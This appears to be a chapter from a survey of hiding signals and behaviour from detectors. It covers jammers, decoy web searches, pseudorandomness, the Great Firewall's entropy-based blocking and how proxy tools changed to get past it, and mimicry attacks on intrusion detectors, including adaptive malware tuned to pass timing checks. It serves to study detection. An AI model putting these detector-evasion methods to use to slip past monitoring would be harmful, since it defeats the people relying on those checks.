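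A jammer, a transmitter that broadcasts noise, can provide unpredictable noise. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) studied a jammer that picks a random power between zero and a maximum for each period, without knowing whether the sender is transmitting. The warden knows the rules the jammer follows and exactly when the sender might transmit, but not the power the jammer has picked. Each pick is independent, so the warden can't learn about the present one from other periods. Sobers and colleagues proved that the warden's best detector compares the total power with a threshold, and that the sender can stay hidden from this detector while transmitting at a constant power.

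Suppose the jammer's power at the warden varies uniformly between 0 and 100, the receiver noise is 1 and the hidden signal is 10. The total then ranges uniformly from 1 to 101 without the signal and from 11 to 111 with it. The warden can be certain only when the total is below 11, which happens a tenth of the time without the signal, or above 101, which happens a tenth of the time with it. The total variation distance is therefore 0.1, even if the warden measures the total perfectly. The jammer also disturbs the intended receiver, but the sender could still get about 68,000 bits through in a million readings even if the jammer stayed at full power and the receiver could remove none of its noise.

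A jammer with fixed power is much less useful than one whose power varies at random. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) explains that fixed-power artificial noise can help when the warden has a limited number of readings, but that the power must vary at random when the readings are unlimited. Coordination between the jammer and the sender helps more. Sobers and colleagues note that a jammer who knew when the sender was transmitting could lower its own power by the amount the sender added, keeping the total constant. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017) shows that a sender who knows the noise itself, while the warden does not, can also communicate covertly at a positive rate.

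Natural variation can replace a jammer. In *Covert Communication in Fading Channels under Channel Uncertainty* (2017), the sender hides one transmission behind another meant for an ordinary user, much as in the model of Ahmadi and colleagues. But here the strength of the received signals changes unpredictably, as it does when radio waves reflect off moving objects, and the warden does not know the channel exactly.

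### Random noise with a regular shape

Noise can be random and still be partly predictable. A real transmitter sends each random number as a pulse. If the pulses have a known shape and arrive at regular intervals, a warden can estimate each pulse's height and subtract the pulse. The proof by Sobers and colleagues leaves out this possibility because it models a transmission as a list of numbers, without the pulses that carry them.

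Li, Towsley and Goeckel (2020), in *Covert Communication in Continuous-Time Systems*, simulated a warden who takes advantage of the pulses. The jammer was 100 times as strong as the receiver noise, and the hidden signal was about three times as strong as that noise. The jammer's pulses and the hidden signal's pulses were offset by a sixth of the interval between pulses. Over 1,000 trials, a detector that subtracted its estimate of the jammer's signal and then measured the remaining power did better than one that measured the total power.

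To restore the positive rate, Li and colleagues had both the sender and the jammer transmit their pulses at random times. They also varied the jammer's average number of pulses so that the count would not reveal the sender. They designed a second scheme for when the jammer does not know how strong the sender will appear to the warden. In this scheme, the jammer transmits at several power levels at once. The number of levels that could be mistaken for the sender's follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent events) with mean λ, and the sender adds one more level.

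Li and colleagues calculated that the total variation distance is then at most 1/√(2πλ), even if the warden can see every level and doesn't know only who is using each one. An average of 16 decoy levels brings the distance down to 0.1. If the jammer always used exactly 16, a warden who counted 17 would know that the sender was transmitting.

### Decoy web searches

Some people try to hide their web searches from search engines by mixing them with automatic ones. The best-known tool for this is TrackMeNot, a browser extension released in 2006 after AOL disclosed the searches of 650,000 users. It is meant to stop search engines from building profiles of users' interests. The announcement of a conference talk, The Next HOPE's *TrackMeNot* (2010), says the aim is to make it plausible that any given query was automatic, and the challenge is to search like a human. The early versions fell short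 of this, and *TrackMeNot* (2011) describes them as fairly simplistic and without strong privacy guarantees.

Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, examined TrackMeNot's code and tested how well its decoy queries worked. The program starts with a list of queries taken from news feeds and recent popular searches. It picks one at random, sometimes shortens it or puts it in quotation marks, and sends it to the search engine. It then replaces an old query on the list with a new phrase from the results page. It also does this with results from the user's own searches, so the list gradually drifts towards the user's interests. The program can send related queries in bursts, as people do, and sometimes clicks on a result while avoiding advertisements.

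Peddinti and Saxena chose 60 users with different habits from the AOL data and replayed a month of each user's real searches from a browser running TrackMeNot. The search engine in this experiment already had each user's searches from the previous two months, plus 42,334 decoys they had collected by running a separate copy of TrackMeNot for a week. The researchers trained standard classifiers on these two sets, using only the words in each query.

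On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real queries and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. The results varied widely between users, from under 10% of real queries to all of them. The average is also less reliable than it looks, because it uses the best result from several classifiers and because two groups of five users, whose queries were nearly all identified, raise it from about 39%. Peddinti and Saxena explained one group's result by timing, since those users searched only at weekends and any weekday query had to be a decoy. But the classifiers did not use dates, and the other group also searched on weekdays.

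TrackMeNot makes so many random choices that no two copies send the same queries, yet a classifier trained on decoys from one copy could recognize decoys from others. It can do this by learning which words are typical of decoys and which of the user, without predicting the next decoy. All the copies in the experiment started from the same default news feeds, and the training copy ran at about the same time as the rest, so they probably picked up many of the same topics. A search engine could run its own copy at any time to collect training decoys. The experiment did not test users who chose their own feeds, whose decoys might be harder to recognize.

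Peddinti and Saxena also replayed one user's searches with five different rates of decoys. Logistic regression, essentially the same method as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy spam filter, identified 56.25% of the real queries at every rate. Naive Bayes did equally well at the lower rates but identified almost none of them at five or ten decoys a minute.

Peddinti and Saxena's error rates suggest that sending more decoys can help, although they concluded that it may not. At ten decoys a minute, TrackMeNot would send about 430,000 in a month, and logistic regression mistook 0.06% of decoys for real queries, which would be about 260. If the user made 100 real searches and the classifier identified 56 of them, fewer than one in five of the queries it labelled real would be real. At 30 decoys an hour, the reported error rate was zero, so practically every query labelled real was real. As in intrusion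 detection, the base rate matters, but here false alarms protect the person being observed.

The attack also needed the particular user's search history. Classifiers trained on one person's past searches identified none of the real queries from three other people. Methods that group queries without labelled examples also failed, at least with default settings, because they put real queries and decoys in the same group. A search engine with no record of a user from before they installed TrackMeNot would have had much more difficulty with these methods.

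Even if no classifier could recognize the decoys, the search engine would still receive every real query, including any name or phone number in it, and see the address of the user's computer. TrackMeNot's developers recommended combining it with an anonymizing network such as Tor, which sends queries through a series of relay servers to hide where they come from, but not what they say. Peddinti and Saxena (2014) extended their evaluation to these networks in *Web search query privacy*.

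## Imitating randomness, and when looking random attracts attention

An adversary who needs noise that a detector cannot predict usually gets it from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks like coin flips. Two parties who share the seed can compute the same noise, so a jammer's intended receiver can subtract it, but a detector without the seed cannot.

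### What a pseudorandom generator guarantees

The total variation distance between the program's output and true coin flips is almost 1, the maximum. A 128-bit seed has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the program can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. A detector with unlimited computing power could run the program on every seed and check whether any output matched the data. At a billion billion seeds a second, this would take about 10 trillion years.

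The guarantee therefore covers only efficient tests, those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Write G(s) for the output on a random seed s, r for a string of coin flips of the same length, and T for a test that answers 1 if it takes the data for generated. The program G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every efficient test T, the gap

|Pr[T(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[T(r) = 1]|

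is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 over any power of the seed's length. The gap is a kind of total variation distance that counts only the differences an efficient program can find.

The binary digits of π pass the standard statistical tests for randomness, but anyone who recognizes them can predict the rest, so passing those tests is not enough. A designer cannot try every efficient test either, but in 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that it is enough to consider tests that try to predict the next bit. A sequence passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient program, given the bits so far, can predict the next one noticeably better than by guessing.

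Half of the proof is easy. If some program predicts the tenth bit from the first nine with 60% accuracy, a test can run that program and output 1 whenever the prediction is right. The test outputs 1 for 60% of generated strings and 50% of random ones.

The other half turns a test into a predictor. Suppose a test's rates of outputting 1 on generated and random strings of n bits differ by δ. Replacing the bits of a random string with the generator's bits, one at a time from the left, changes the rate by δ in total, so at least one replacement, say of bit i, changes it by δ/n or more. (If the change is a decrease, swapping the test's two outputs makes it an increase.) To predict bit i, the predictor takes the generator's first i − 1 bits, guesses the next bit by flipping a coin, fills the rest of the string with more coin flips and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test outputs 1 and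 reverses it otherwise. The resulting prediction is right with probability at least ½ + δ/n.

Dividing by n makes the guarantee weaker in practice than it sounds. A test with a gap of 0.1 on million-bit strings yields a predictor that may be right only 50.00001% of the time. To rule out such a test, a designer has to rule out even that advantage at every position.

### What the guarantee rests on

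Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because no publicly known method recovers the primes quickly on an ordinary computer.

One way to build a pseudorandom generator starts with a one-way function f that only rearranges the strings of a given length, so that a random input x gives an equally random output f(x). It also uses a single bit of information about x that is easy to compute from x but practically impossible to guess from f(x) better than chance. Adding that bit to the end of f(x) gives a string one bit longer than x, and by Yao's theorem this string passes every efficient test for randomness. Applying f repeatedly yields another bit each time.

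If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then neither one-way functions nor pseudorandom generators exist. The question was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described what was at stake for encryption. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models had disproved another hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain search problems take exponentially long in the worst case. Independent researchers were examining the claim. One-way functions could survive such a disproof, since they only need to be too hard for efficient programs to invert, but it would show that wide acceptance of an assumption is weaker evidence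 than proof.

The US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to stronger encryption after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026). Government agencies added that they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

The guarantee also requires a secret seed with enough possible values. From 2006 to 2008, a programming error in the Debian operating system left its generator with only about 32,000 possible seeds for a given type of machine and key, so an attacker could try them all. *Comments on certain past cryptographic flaws affecting fully encrypted censorship circumvention protocols* (Fifield, 2023) describes a subtler flaw in software whose traffic was supposed to look like random bytes but included keys that were not uniformly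 distributed.

If the assumptions hold, the adversary can generate as much noise as it wants from a seed of a few dozen characters, and no detector with realistic computing power can subtract it. Such a detector can't distinguish encrypted data from random data either, so encrypted data can replace the random choices in a perfectly hidden message. But Yao's theorem is about whether the output can be distinguished from coin flips, not whether a detector expects coin flips.

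### People asked to be random

People are much worse than a random number generator at producing random sequences. When psychologists ask them to write down imaginary coin flips, most people switch between heads and tails too often. Wagenaar (1972) found this in most of the experiments surveyed in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, report that people consider a switching rate of about 60% most random, while a fair coin switches half the time. A common explanation is that people expect even a short stretch of flips to be balanced, so a long run looks wrong to them. In 200 fair flips, the chance of at least one run of six or more is about 97%, but people inventing a sequence rarely include one.

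A detector can test for this by counting switches. Over n flips, a fair coin switches about n/2 times, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Someone who switches 60% of the time is therefore 0.2√n standard deviations above that average.

| Flips | Switches expected by chance | Standard deviation | Switches at 60% | Distance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 1 standard deviation |
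| 100 | 50 | 5 | 60 | 2 standard deviations |
| 400 | 200 | 10 | 240 | 4 standard deviations |

In 100 flips, a fair coin switches between heads and tails 60 or more times about 3% of the time, so that count is suspicious but proves little. In 400 flips, it switches 240 or more times only about once in 30,000 tries. If an operator sets the alarm to go off for 0.1% of fair coins, it would catch about 13% of people who switch 60% of the time after 100 flips, and about 80% of them after 400.

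Counting heads would catch none of them, because a sequence with too many switches can still be exactly half heads. The detector has to count switches instead. The excess of switches also makes the sequence predictable, as Yao's theorem implies, because a predictor that always bets on a switch is right 60% of the time.

People can learn to imitate randomness better. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, Neuringer (1986) had people enter sequences of two digits and showed them after each round how they scored on several statistical measures. After long practice, their sequences matched a computer's random numbers on as many as ten measures, though a sequence could match on all of them and still be predictable in some other way. Competition also helped in Rapoport and Budescu's (1992) *Generation of Random Series in Two-Person Strictly Competitive Games*, where people who had to outguess an opponent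 produced sequences closer to random than people told to imitate a coin.

### Machines that guess the next choice

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines to exploit these habits in the game of matching pennies. The player chooses one of two sides, and the machine tries to guess which. A player who chooses by flipping a coin loses half the time to any opponent.

David Hagelbarger's machine looked for patterns in how a player reacted to recent wins and losses. *SEER, a Sequence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) reports that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against visitors and colleagues, or 53.3%. This edge is small, but over so many plays it is 6.5 standard deviations above chance.

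Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine that did better. *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine* (1953) describes how it distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player won or lost the play before last, whether the player then stayed with the same choice or switched, and whether the player won or lost that next play. For each situation, the machine stored whether the player had stayed or switched after the last two times it came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted the player would do it again, and otherwise it chose at random. It won about 59% of some 8,500 plays.

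The machine needed only sixteen remembered choices to do this, so the players' habits must have been simple and common. Its own rule was just as simple, and a player who knew it could do the opposite of whatever the machine predicted, then repeat that choice at the next random guess to set up a new wrong prediction. Such a player would win every predicted play and half of the random ones, or three plays out of four, but keeping track of eight situations mentally is hard.

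### Serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have practice, strong incentives and opponents who study them. A tennis player who always serves to the same side, or always alternates, is easy for the receiver to predict. In game theory, the best strategy against an opponent who looks for such patterns is called minimax play, and it has two observable features. The server should win points at the same rate in both directions, since otherwise it would help to use the better one more, and each choice should be independent of the earlier ones.

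*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) tested minimax theory on serves from ten matches between leading players. The win rates for the two directions were consistent with the theory, but the players switched direction too often to be random, though less so than people in laboratory experiments. Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007), in a comment on the paper, used a wider set of matches and did not find that players switched too often. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders) used nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted the theory remarkably well, women's fitted it somewhat less well, and higher-ranked players came closer to it than lower-ranked ones.

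The best support for the theory came from penalty kicks. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Palacios-Huerta analyzed 1,417 kicks in professional soccer. If the goalkeeper dived to the wrong side, the kicker scored about 94% of the time. If the goalkeeper guessed correctly, the rate was 70% on the kicker's stronger side and 58% on the weaker one. Given these rates, a kicker should aim at the weaker side 38.5% of the time so that the goalkeeper gains nothing by favouring either side. The kickers did so 40% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also detected no dependence between a player's successive choices.

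"No detectable dependence" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because individual players take few penalties, and the study included some with as few as 30. After 40 kicks, a player who switched sides 60% of the time would be only 1.3 standard deviations from chance. Penalties are also often weeks apart, which probably makes it easier for players not to react to the last one.

Studies with larger samples have found more patterns. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, examined over three million baseball pitches and 125,000 play choices in American football. Teams in both sports switched between options too often. They estimated that correcting this and other errors could be worth up to two extra wins a season to a baseball team. Over three million choices between two equally likely options, a switching rate of just 50.1% would be 3.5 standard deviations from chance,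 so a sample this large can reveal habits far too weak for an opponent to notice during a game.

A server only has to keep the receiver from exploiting a habit within a match, but someone hiding a signal in supposedly random choices has to worry about an analyst with years of stored data. A pseudorandom generator would work better for this than even a trained human mind, provided the analyst expects randomness.

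### When random data was the pattern

In November 2021, the Great Firewall, China's national system for filtering internet traffic, began to block connections because they looked random. The firewall blocks many foreign websites, and users get around it by connecting to a proxy, a server abroad that forwards their requests. Most encrypted web traffic uses a protocol called TLS, which starts with a partly readable exchange in a standard format. Censors can look for identifying details in formats like this, so the developers of proxy tools such as Shadowsocks, VMess and obfs4 encrypted everything from the first byte. They hoped that censors would then find no recognizable features in the traffic.

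On November 6, 2021, users began to report that their proxies had stopped working. Since 2019, China's Great Firewall had flagged suspicious connections and then contacted the server to check whether it was a proxy. Now it cut connections in real time, usually without checking first. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* that the firewall used a few crude rules to exempt connections that were unlikely to be fully encrypted, and blocked the rest. It did this without any description of proxy traffic.

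Wu and colleagues could not see the firewall's code or settings, so they tested it from outside. They rented computers in China and had them send chosen data to servers in the United States that accepted connections but never replied. When a message triggered blocking, the firewall dropped all further traffic from the sender to the same port of that server for up to three minutes. Five failed connections in a row therefore indicated blocking. Because the firewall blocked only some of the connections that met its criteria, they tried each message up to 25 times before concluding that it was allowed.

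The first guesses about the firewall's rule were wrong. Anonymous, Bock and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the later one, ran tests in November and December 2021. Random bytes triggered blocking and a repeated letter A did not, which suggested that the firewall measured entropy. But the firewall also let through some messages with very high entropy and blocked some with very low entropy. The team then proposed that it blocked messages with less than 70% printable characters (letters, digits, punctuation and spaces), which fitted the data better but was also wrong.

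In a simpler experiment, Wu and colleagues sent 256 messages, each repeating a different byte value 100 times. A byte has eight bits, so this covered every possible value. Forty messages triggered blocking, and in all forty the repeated byte had exactly four bits set to 1, as in 00001111. The other thirty byte values with four bits set to 1 did not trigger blocking, and all of them represent printable characters. This showed that the firewall counted bits and made exceptions for text.

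To confirm the first rule, the researchers combined two byte values that the firewall allowed separately, one with seven bits set and the other with one. The firewall blocked a message that alternated between them, which averaged four set bits per byte. The researchers then tested 401 messages of 50 bytes, with 0 to 400 bits set, in shuffled order. The firewall blocked messages that averaged between 3.4 and 4.6 set bits per byte and allowed the rest. The one exception was a message averaging 4.26, which it allowed and which consisted mostly of printable characters.

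The firewall treated forty messages as random even though each was a predictable string of 100 identical bytes. It tested only whether about half of the bits were 1, as they are in random data. This test is much weaker than those in Yao's theorem, but it is fast enough to run on a country's traffic, and ordinary connections seldom pass it without also containing text. For example, the opening message of a TLS connection from the Chrome browser averaged only 1.56 1s per byte because much of it was zeros.

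### Why random data could not escape

For one random byte, the number of set bits has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8 × ¼ = 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41. Averaging over 200 bytes divides this by √200, which leaves 0.1. The edges of the band are 0.6 from the mean, or six standard deviations, so a random message of this length is almost certain to fall inside it. The probability increases with message length. For 50 bytes, the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 99.7% of random messages fall in the band.

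The firewall examined only the first packet of data from the user and let the connection through if it met any of the five conditions that Wu and colleagues inferred. The right-hand column gives the probability that 200 random bytes would meet each condition by chance.

| Exempt if | Chance for 200 random bytes |
|---|---|
| Average set bits at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 | 2 in a billion |
| First six bytes printable | 0.26% |
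| More than half of the bytes printable | about 0.01% |
| More than 20 printable bytes in a row | 1 in 10 million |
| Start matches TLS or HTTP, the protocols of the web | about 1 in a million |

About 99.7% of random packets would meet none of the conditions. The exemptions for text covered only the characters used in English and similar languages. Messages in Chinese characters triggered blocking in both encodings the researchers tried, perhaps because plain Chinese text is rare at the start of a connection.

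To estimate the false alarm rate, Wu and colleagues applied the inferred rules to 1.7 billion connections on the University of Colorado Boulder's network, without blocking anything. About 0.6% of the connections, or 9.7 million, met none of the conditions. The researchers assumed that hardly anybody at an American university needs a proxy to evade censorship, so they counted all of these as false alarms.

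They checked this by looking for signs of randomness. Six random bytes have about 280 trillion possible values, so if the 9.7 million connections had been fully encrypted, almost no two would have started with the same six. There were only 442,928 different openings, and the most common one accounted for 5% of the connections. Many of the connections must have used ordinary protocols with fixed openings. When the researchers sent each of these openings, followed by random data, through the real firewall, it allowed only one, and from that they identified another TLS pattern on the exempt list. The inferred rules were therefore close to complete, at least for the kinds of traffic seen on that network.

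A detector that catches 99.7% of random packets and falsely flags 0.6% of ordinary ones shows that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.99. The proxy tools had made their traffic practically indistinguishable from random bits, which made it easy to distinguish from everything else on the network.

### Rare proxies and a cautious censor

Because proxy connections are rare, even a false alarm rate of 0.6% would be a problem for a censor who applied the rules everywhere. If one connection in 1,000 went to a proxy, about six out of seven blocked connections would be innocent.

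The firewall avoided this by monitoring only networks where proxies are common. Wu and colleagues tested 5.5 million internet addresses and found that 98% were unaffected. All of the affected networks belonged to companies that rent out servers, where people usually set up proxies. If one in ten connections to such networks went to a proxy, about 95% of the connections blocked by the same test would be to real proxies.

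The firewall also acted on only about 26% of the connections to these networks. Wu and colleagues estimated this from 109,489 affected addresses, where the number of successful connections before the first blocked one matched an independent 26.3% chance of blocking each connection. They suggested that blocking only some connections saved computing power and reduced harm to innocent traffic. For single connections, this reduces true and false alarms by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A program that connects once has a 74% chance of escaping even if its traffic looks random, but a proxy user makes many connections to the same server, and the chance of getting through ten in a row is only about 5%.

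### Hiding content and hiding presence

The encryption kept the firewall from reading the messages, as its designers intended. But hiding the fact that someone is sending encrypted messages works only if enough innocent traffic also looks random. If a tenth of ordinary connections had been fully encrypted from the first byte, the same rules would have blocked about that share of ordinary connections instead of 0.6%, which would have been much harder for the censor to accept. Random-looking radio signals are safer because receivers pick up random noise even when nobody is transmitting.

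Sometimes the adversary can create this cover itself. VeraCrypt, a disk encryption program, normally fills the unused space of an encrypted volume with random data when it creates the volume. A second, hidden volume in that space looks the same as the random data, so the owner can reveal the password to the outer volume without revealing whether a hidden volume exists. Anyone who finds the outer volume can still see that the owner uses encryption.

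After Wu and colleagues began sharing their findings with proxy developers in January 2022, several widely used tools soon changed the surface statistics of the first packet to make it look less random, while keeping its content encrypted. Moving the share of set bits out of the firewall's band added at most about 18% to the length of the data. These changes reportedly still worked in February 2023. They were easy to make because the firewall's test was crude, but a censor could respond with a better one. For example, it could look for packets whose share of set bits is so far from one half that random data would almost never match it, which could identify the altered packets unless ordinary traffic often had a similar share.

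### The blocking since 2023

Wu and colleagues still observed the blocking on March 7, 2023, but by March 15 random data no longer triggered it. When they retested 142,827 addresses that had been affected the year before, only about 6,000 still seemed to be affected, and they attributed these largely to ordinary network failures.

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows why the blocking ended. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily recorded in 2025, the study's co-author Jackson Sippe guessed that the method may have needed too much computing power, or that the censors may have wanted the equipment for other purposes. The timing also suggests a political motive, since the blocking began two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended within days of Xi Jinping's reappointment as president. But it lasted 16 months, so it was more than a brief precaution for one event.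 Sippe said that the team had kept measuring and had seen no sign of the blocking's return.

The continued popularity of random-looking protocols in China is weak evidence that the firewall now lets them through. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 commercial proxy services, known locally as airports. About 55% of their access points used Shadowsocks and 30% used VMess. But 92% of the entry servers were inside China, and operators reportedly use private lines to carry traffic from there to servers abroad. A user's random-looking connection may therefore end before it reaches the border.

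Censors can also find proxies without relying on the bytes in the first packet. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) reports that leaked code from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to the Great Firewall, recognizes circumvention tools by the sizes and directions of their packets. Some tools randomize packet sizes and delays to avoid a fixed pattern, but ordinary traffic does not vary in this way, so the randomized traffic can also stand out.

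## Imitating ordinary behaviour

Random-looking traffic stands out on a network where little else looks random, so an adversary often has to look ordinary instead. Security researchers use the term mimicry for shaping an activity so that the features a detector measures match those of normal behaviour. The activity must still achieve its purpose. For example, an intruder who copies files has to send them somewhere, and a scan has to reach its target machines.

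### Keeping the function while changing the features

Let A be the set of activities that would achieve the adversary's aim, and let φ(a) be the features the detector measures when the adversary carries out activity a. Doing nothing would look normal, but it is not in A because it would not achieve the aim. The adversary needs an activity in A whose features fall in the range the detector accepts, and the aim must be worth the effort and resources the activity takes.

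This search is easy when the detector measures few features. Suppose it records 100 actions of ten types but only counts how often each type occurs. A program can perform ten actions of each type in about 2 × 10⁹² different orders, all of which produce the same counts. Almost none of these orders would be useful to an intruder, but the intruder needs only one. The total variation distance between the measured features of normal and harmful activity can be zero even if the full records never overlap.

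Each additional feature the detector checks leaves the adversary fewer activities to choose from. If every feature excluded 90% of the activities that would otherwise work, independently of the others, ten features would leave one in 10 billion. Real features overlap, and an adversary searches deliberately instead of trying activities at random, so this estimate overstates how hard the detector is to evade.

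### From system calls to whole protocols

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), David Wagner and Paolo Soto studied how to evade pH, an intrusion detector that checked short sequences of system calls, like the one Huang and colleagues describe. pH ignored the arguments of the calls, such as which file to open, so an intruder could pad an attack with calls that had no effect until every short sequence looked familiar. Wagner and Soto treated finding such a disguise as a search problem, and their search found one for a known attack on a file server.

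Prahlad Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, did something similar with byte frequencies. The detector PAYL compared the byte frequencies in a packet with those in normal packets of the same length. Attackers often encrypt their code so that each copy looks different, but encryption makes all byte values about equally common, which is unusual in ordinary web traffic. Fogla and colleagues re-encoded and padded an attack until its frequencies matched the normal ones, and it got past PAYL. This disguise makes the data longer. If normal packets have an entropy of 5 bits per byte, an encrypted payload with 8 bits per byte needs at least 1.6 times as many bytes to match them.

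Imitating an entire application is much harder. *The Parrot Is Dead* (Amir Houmansadr, Chad Brubaker and Vitaly Shmatikov, 2013) examined three censorship circumvention tools, including one that disguised its traffic as Skype calls. The researchers found easy ways to tell all three from the software they imitated. For example, the Skype imitation lacked a control connection that the genuine program keeps open alongside each call, and an imitation web server gave the wrong answers to unusual or faulty requests. The researchers argued that imitation fails in principle, because the imitator has to match every quirk, side connection and error response of a particular version of the software, while the censor has to find only one difference. They recommended running the real application and hiding the data inside it.

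That argument is about what a censor could do, but proxy tools got past the Great Firewall in 2022 while imitating almost nothing, because the firewall's test was crude. Unusual behaviour exposes an imitation only if the censor checks for it and genuine software rarely behaves the same way.

### Moving an attack towards the average

A simple way to measure a classifier's resistance to mimicry is to move attacks towards normal behaviour in steps. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, did this with recorded network connections described by 29 features, such as packet counts and durations. They kept six features fixed, including the protocol, and moved the other 23 towards their average over benign connections:

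new value = (1 − ε) × old value + ε × benign average.

At ε = 0 the attack is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it exactly matches the average. After each step, the researchers corrected impossible values such as fractions of a packet. They compared XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that read each connection's features as a line of text. The test set had 15,000 attacks and 15,000 unaltered benign connections. The table gives detection rates calculated from the published scores.

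| Distance moved towards the benign average | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 95% | 97% |
| 20% | 45% | 94% |
| 40% | 70% | 81% |
| 70% | 49% | 87% |

False alarm rates stayed at 0.6% for XGBoost and 0.8% for RoBERTa throughout, because the benign connections were not altered. The two classifiers performed almost equally well on unaltered attacks, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference between them.

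Moving closer to the average did not always help the attacker. XGBoost detected more attacks at 40% than at 20%, probably because its trees compare single features with fixed cut-offs, and an attack can cross several of them in different directions. At 100%, all the attacks had become identical. XGBoost classified them as normal, while RoBERTa flagged them. The average of normal behaviour may not be normal. If half of all connections send one packet and the other half send 1,001, the average is 501, which no normal connection sends. Atif and Ali expect that copying one genuine connection would be harder to detect.

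RoBERTa had an advantage, but it processed connections about 5,800 times more slowly than XGBoost. When the researchers trained both classifiers on one network and tested them on another, RoBERTa flagged 78% of benign connections, compared with 27% for XGBoost. They trained RoBERTa only once per condition, so another training run might give different numbers.

The test changed numbers in a table and did not check whether real traffic with those numbers could still carry out the attack. Turning altered numbers back into traffic can undo the attack's disguise. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied attacks that fool a detector by changing only the time between packets. When they saved the altered attacks as packet recordings, the times had to be whole microseconds and could not run backwards.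 In their example, these limits returned the detector's score almost to its original value.

### Imitating a connection or a user

A detector can also look at how connections relate to each other. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed in *IDSMorph* that different visits to the same online service look much alike. In ten Google searches for different terms, the sequences of packet sizes had a correlation of about 0.99. This regularity helps a detector recognize normal visits, but it also gives an attacker an easy pattern to copy.

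IDSMorph therefore runs up to four comparisons. It compares a connection with others to the same service and with connections to similar services on other servers. It also compares the client's behaviour with that of other clients, both within the service and across all services. IDSMorph raises an alarm if any comparison shows a large enough difference.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect of imitation with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and here runs from 0 to 100. When an attacker with full knowledge of benign traffic patterns matched individual connections to them at the packet level, the score of the detector IDSMorph fell by less than 2 points. It fell by less than 3 when the attacker also reproduced the interactions of real users. Older detectors lost more than 66 points in a related set of tests, which included attacks that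 matched the packet lengths and byte frequencies of normal traffic.

According to Fu and colleagues, the copied interactions still differed from the way real users move through several steps. They acknowledge that an attacker could remove this difference by coordinating its behaviour across services, but they did not test such an attacker. The system also relies on most of its reference behaviour being benign. Changing its tuning had a larger effect than either form of imitation. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 when grouping connections into services reduced performance by about 9 points.

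IDSMorph also ran for a month on a research organization's network, where it caught every recorded attack and almost never raised a false alarm. At most 0.0005% of the 2.27 billion traffic records were malicious, so this result implies about one false alarm in two billion benign records. The red team chose its own methods and timing, but its attacks included port scans, password guessing and floods of traffic, which do not closely imitate ordinary use. The deployment is therefore better evidence that IDSMorph raises few false alarms than that it resists mimicry.

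### Malware that adapts to its detector

Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, built an adaptive malware program and a detector to catch it, and ran them against each other on isolated virtual machines. The malware first copied files, installed itself permanently and communicated with its operator without setting off any of four established security products running together.

Luo's detector describes each event on a computer by eight properties, including the program's name, the program that started it and the time since the previous event. A small neural network learns which combinations are normal. A separate check measures how regular a program's timing is by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between its actions by their mean. Normal programs tend to act in bursts. Their median ratio was 2.3, and only 5% had a ratio below about 1.5. The ratio for the malware's waiting periods was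 0.31.

Timing was easier to imitate than program names. When Luo trained the malware to match its host's timing, the relative entropy between its timing and normal timing fell from 1.05 to 0.54. The relative entropy for program names remained at 7.3, because the malware used only 37 different programs, compared with 88 in normal activity. Malware can wait longer between actions without changing its task, but to use more programs it has to do things the task does not require.

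Luo showed that less regular timing did not slow the malware down, despite having expected it to. Four runs of 150 actions each kept the average interval at 7.5 seconds and varied only the regularity. The two least regular runs passed the timing check without slowing down. The neural network still flagged about 9% of the events in these two runs, compared with 2.7% of normal events. That difference is too small to judge a single event by, but over about 350 events the network raised 32 flags, seven standard deviations above the 9.5 expected at the normal rate.

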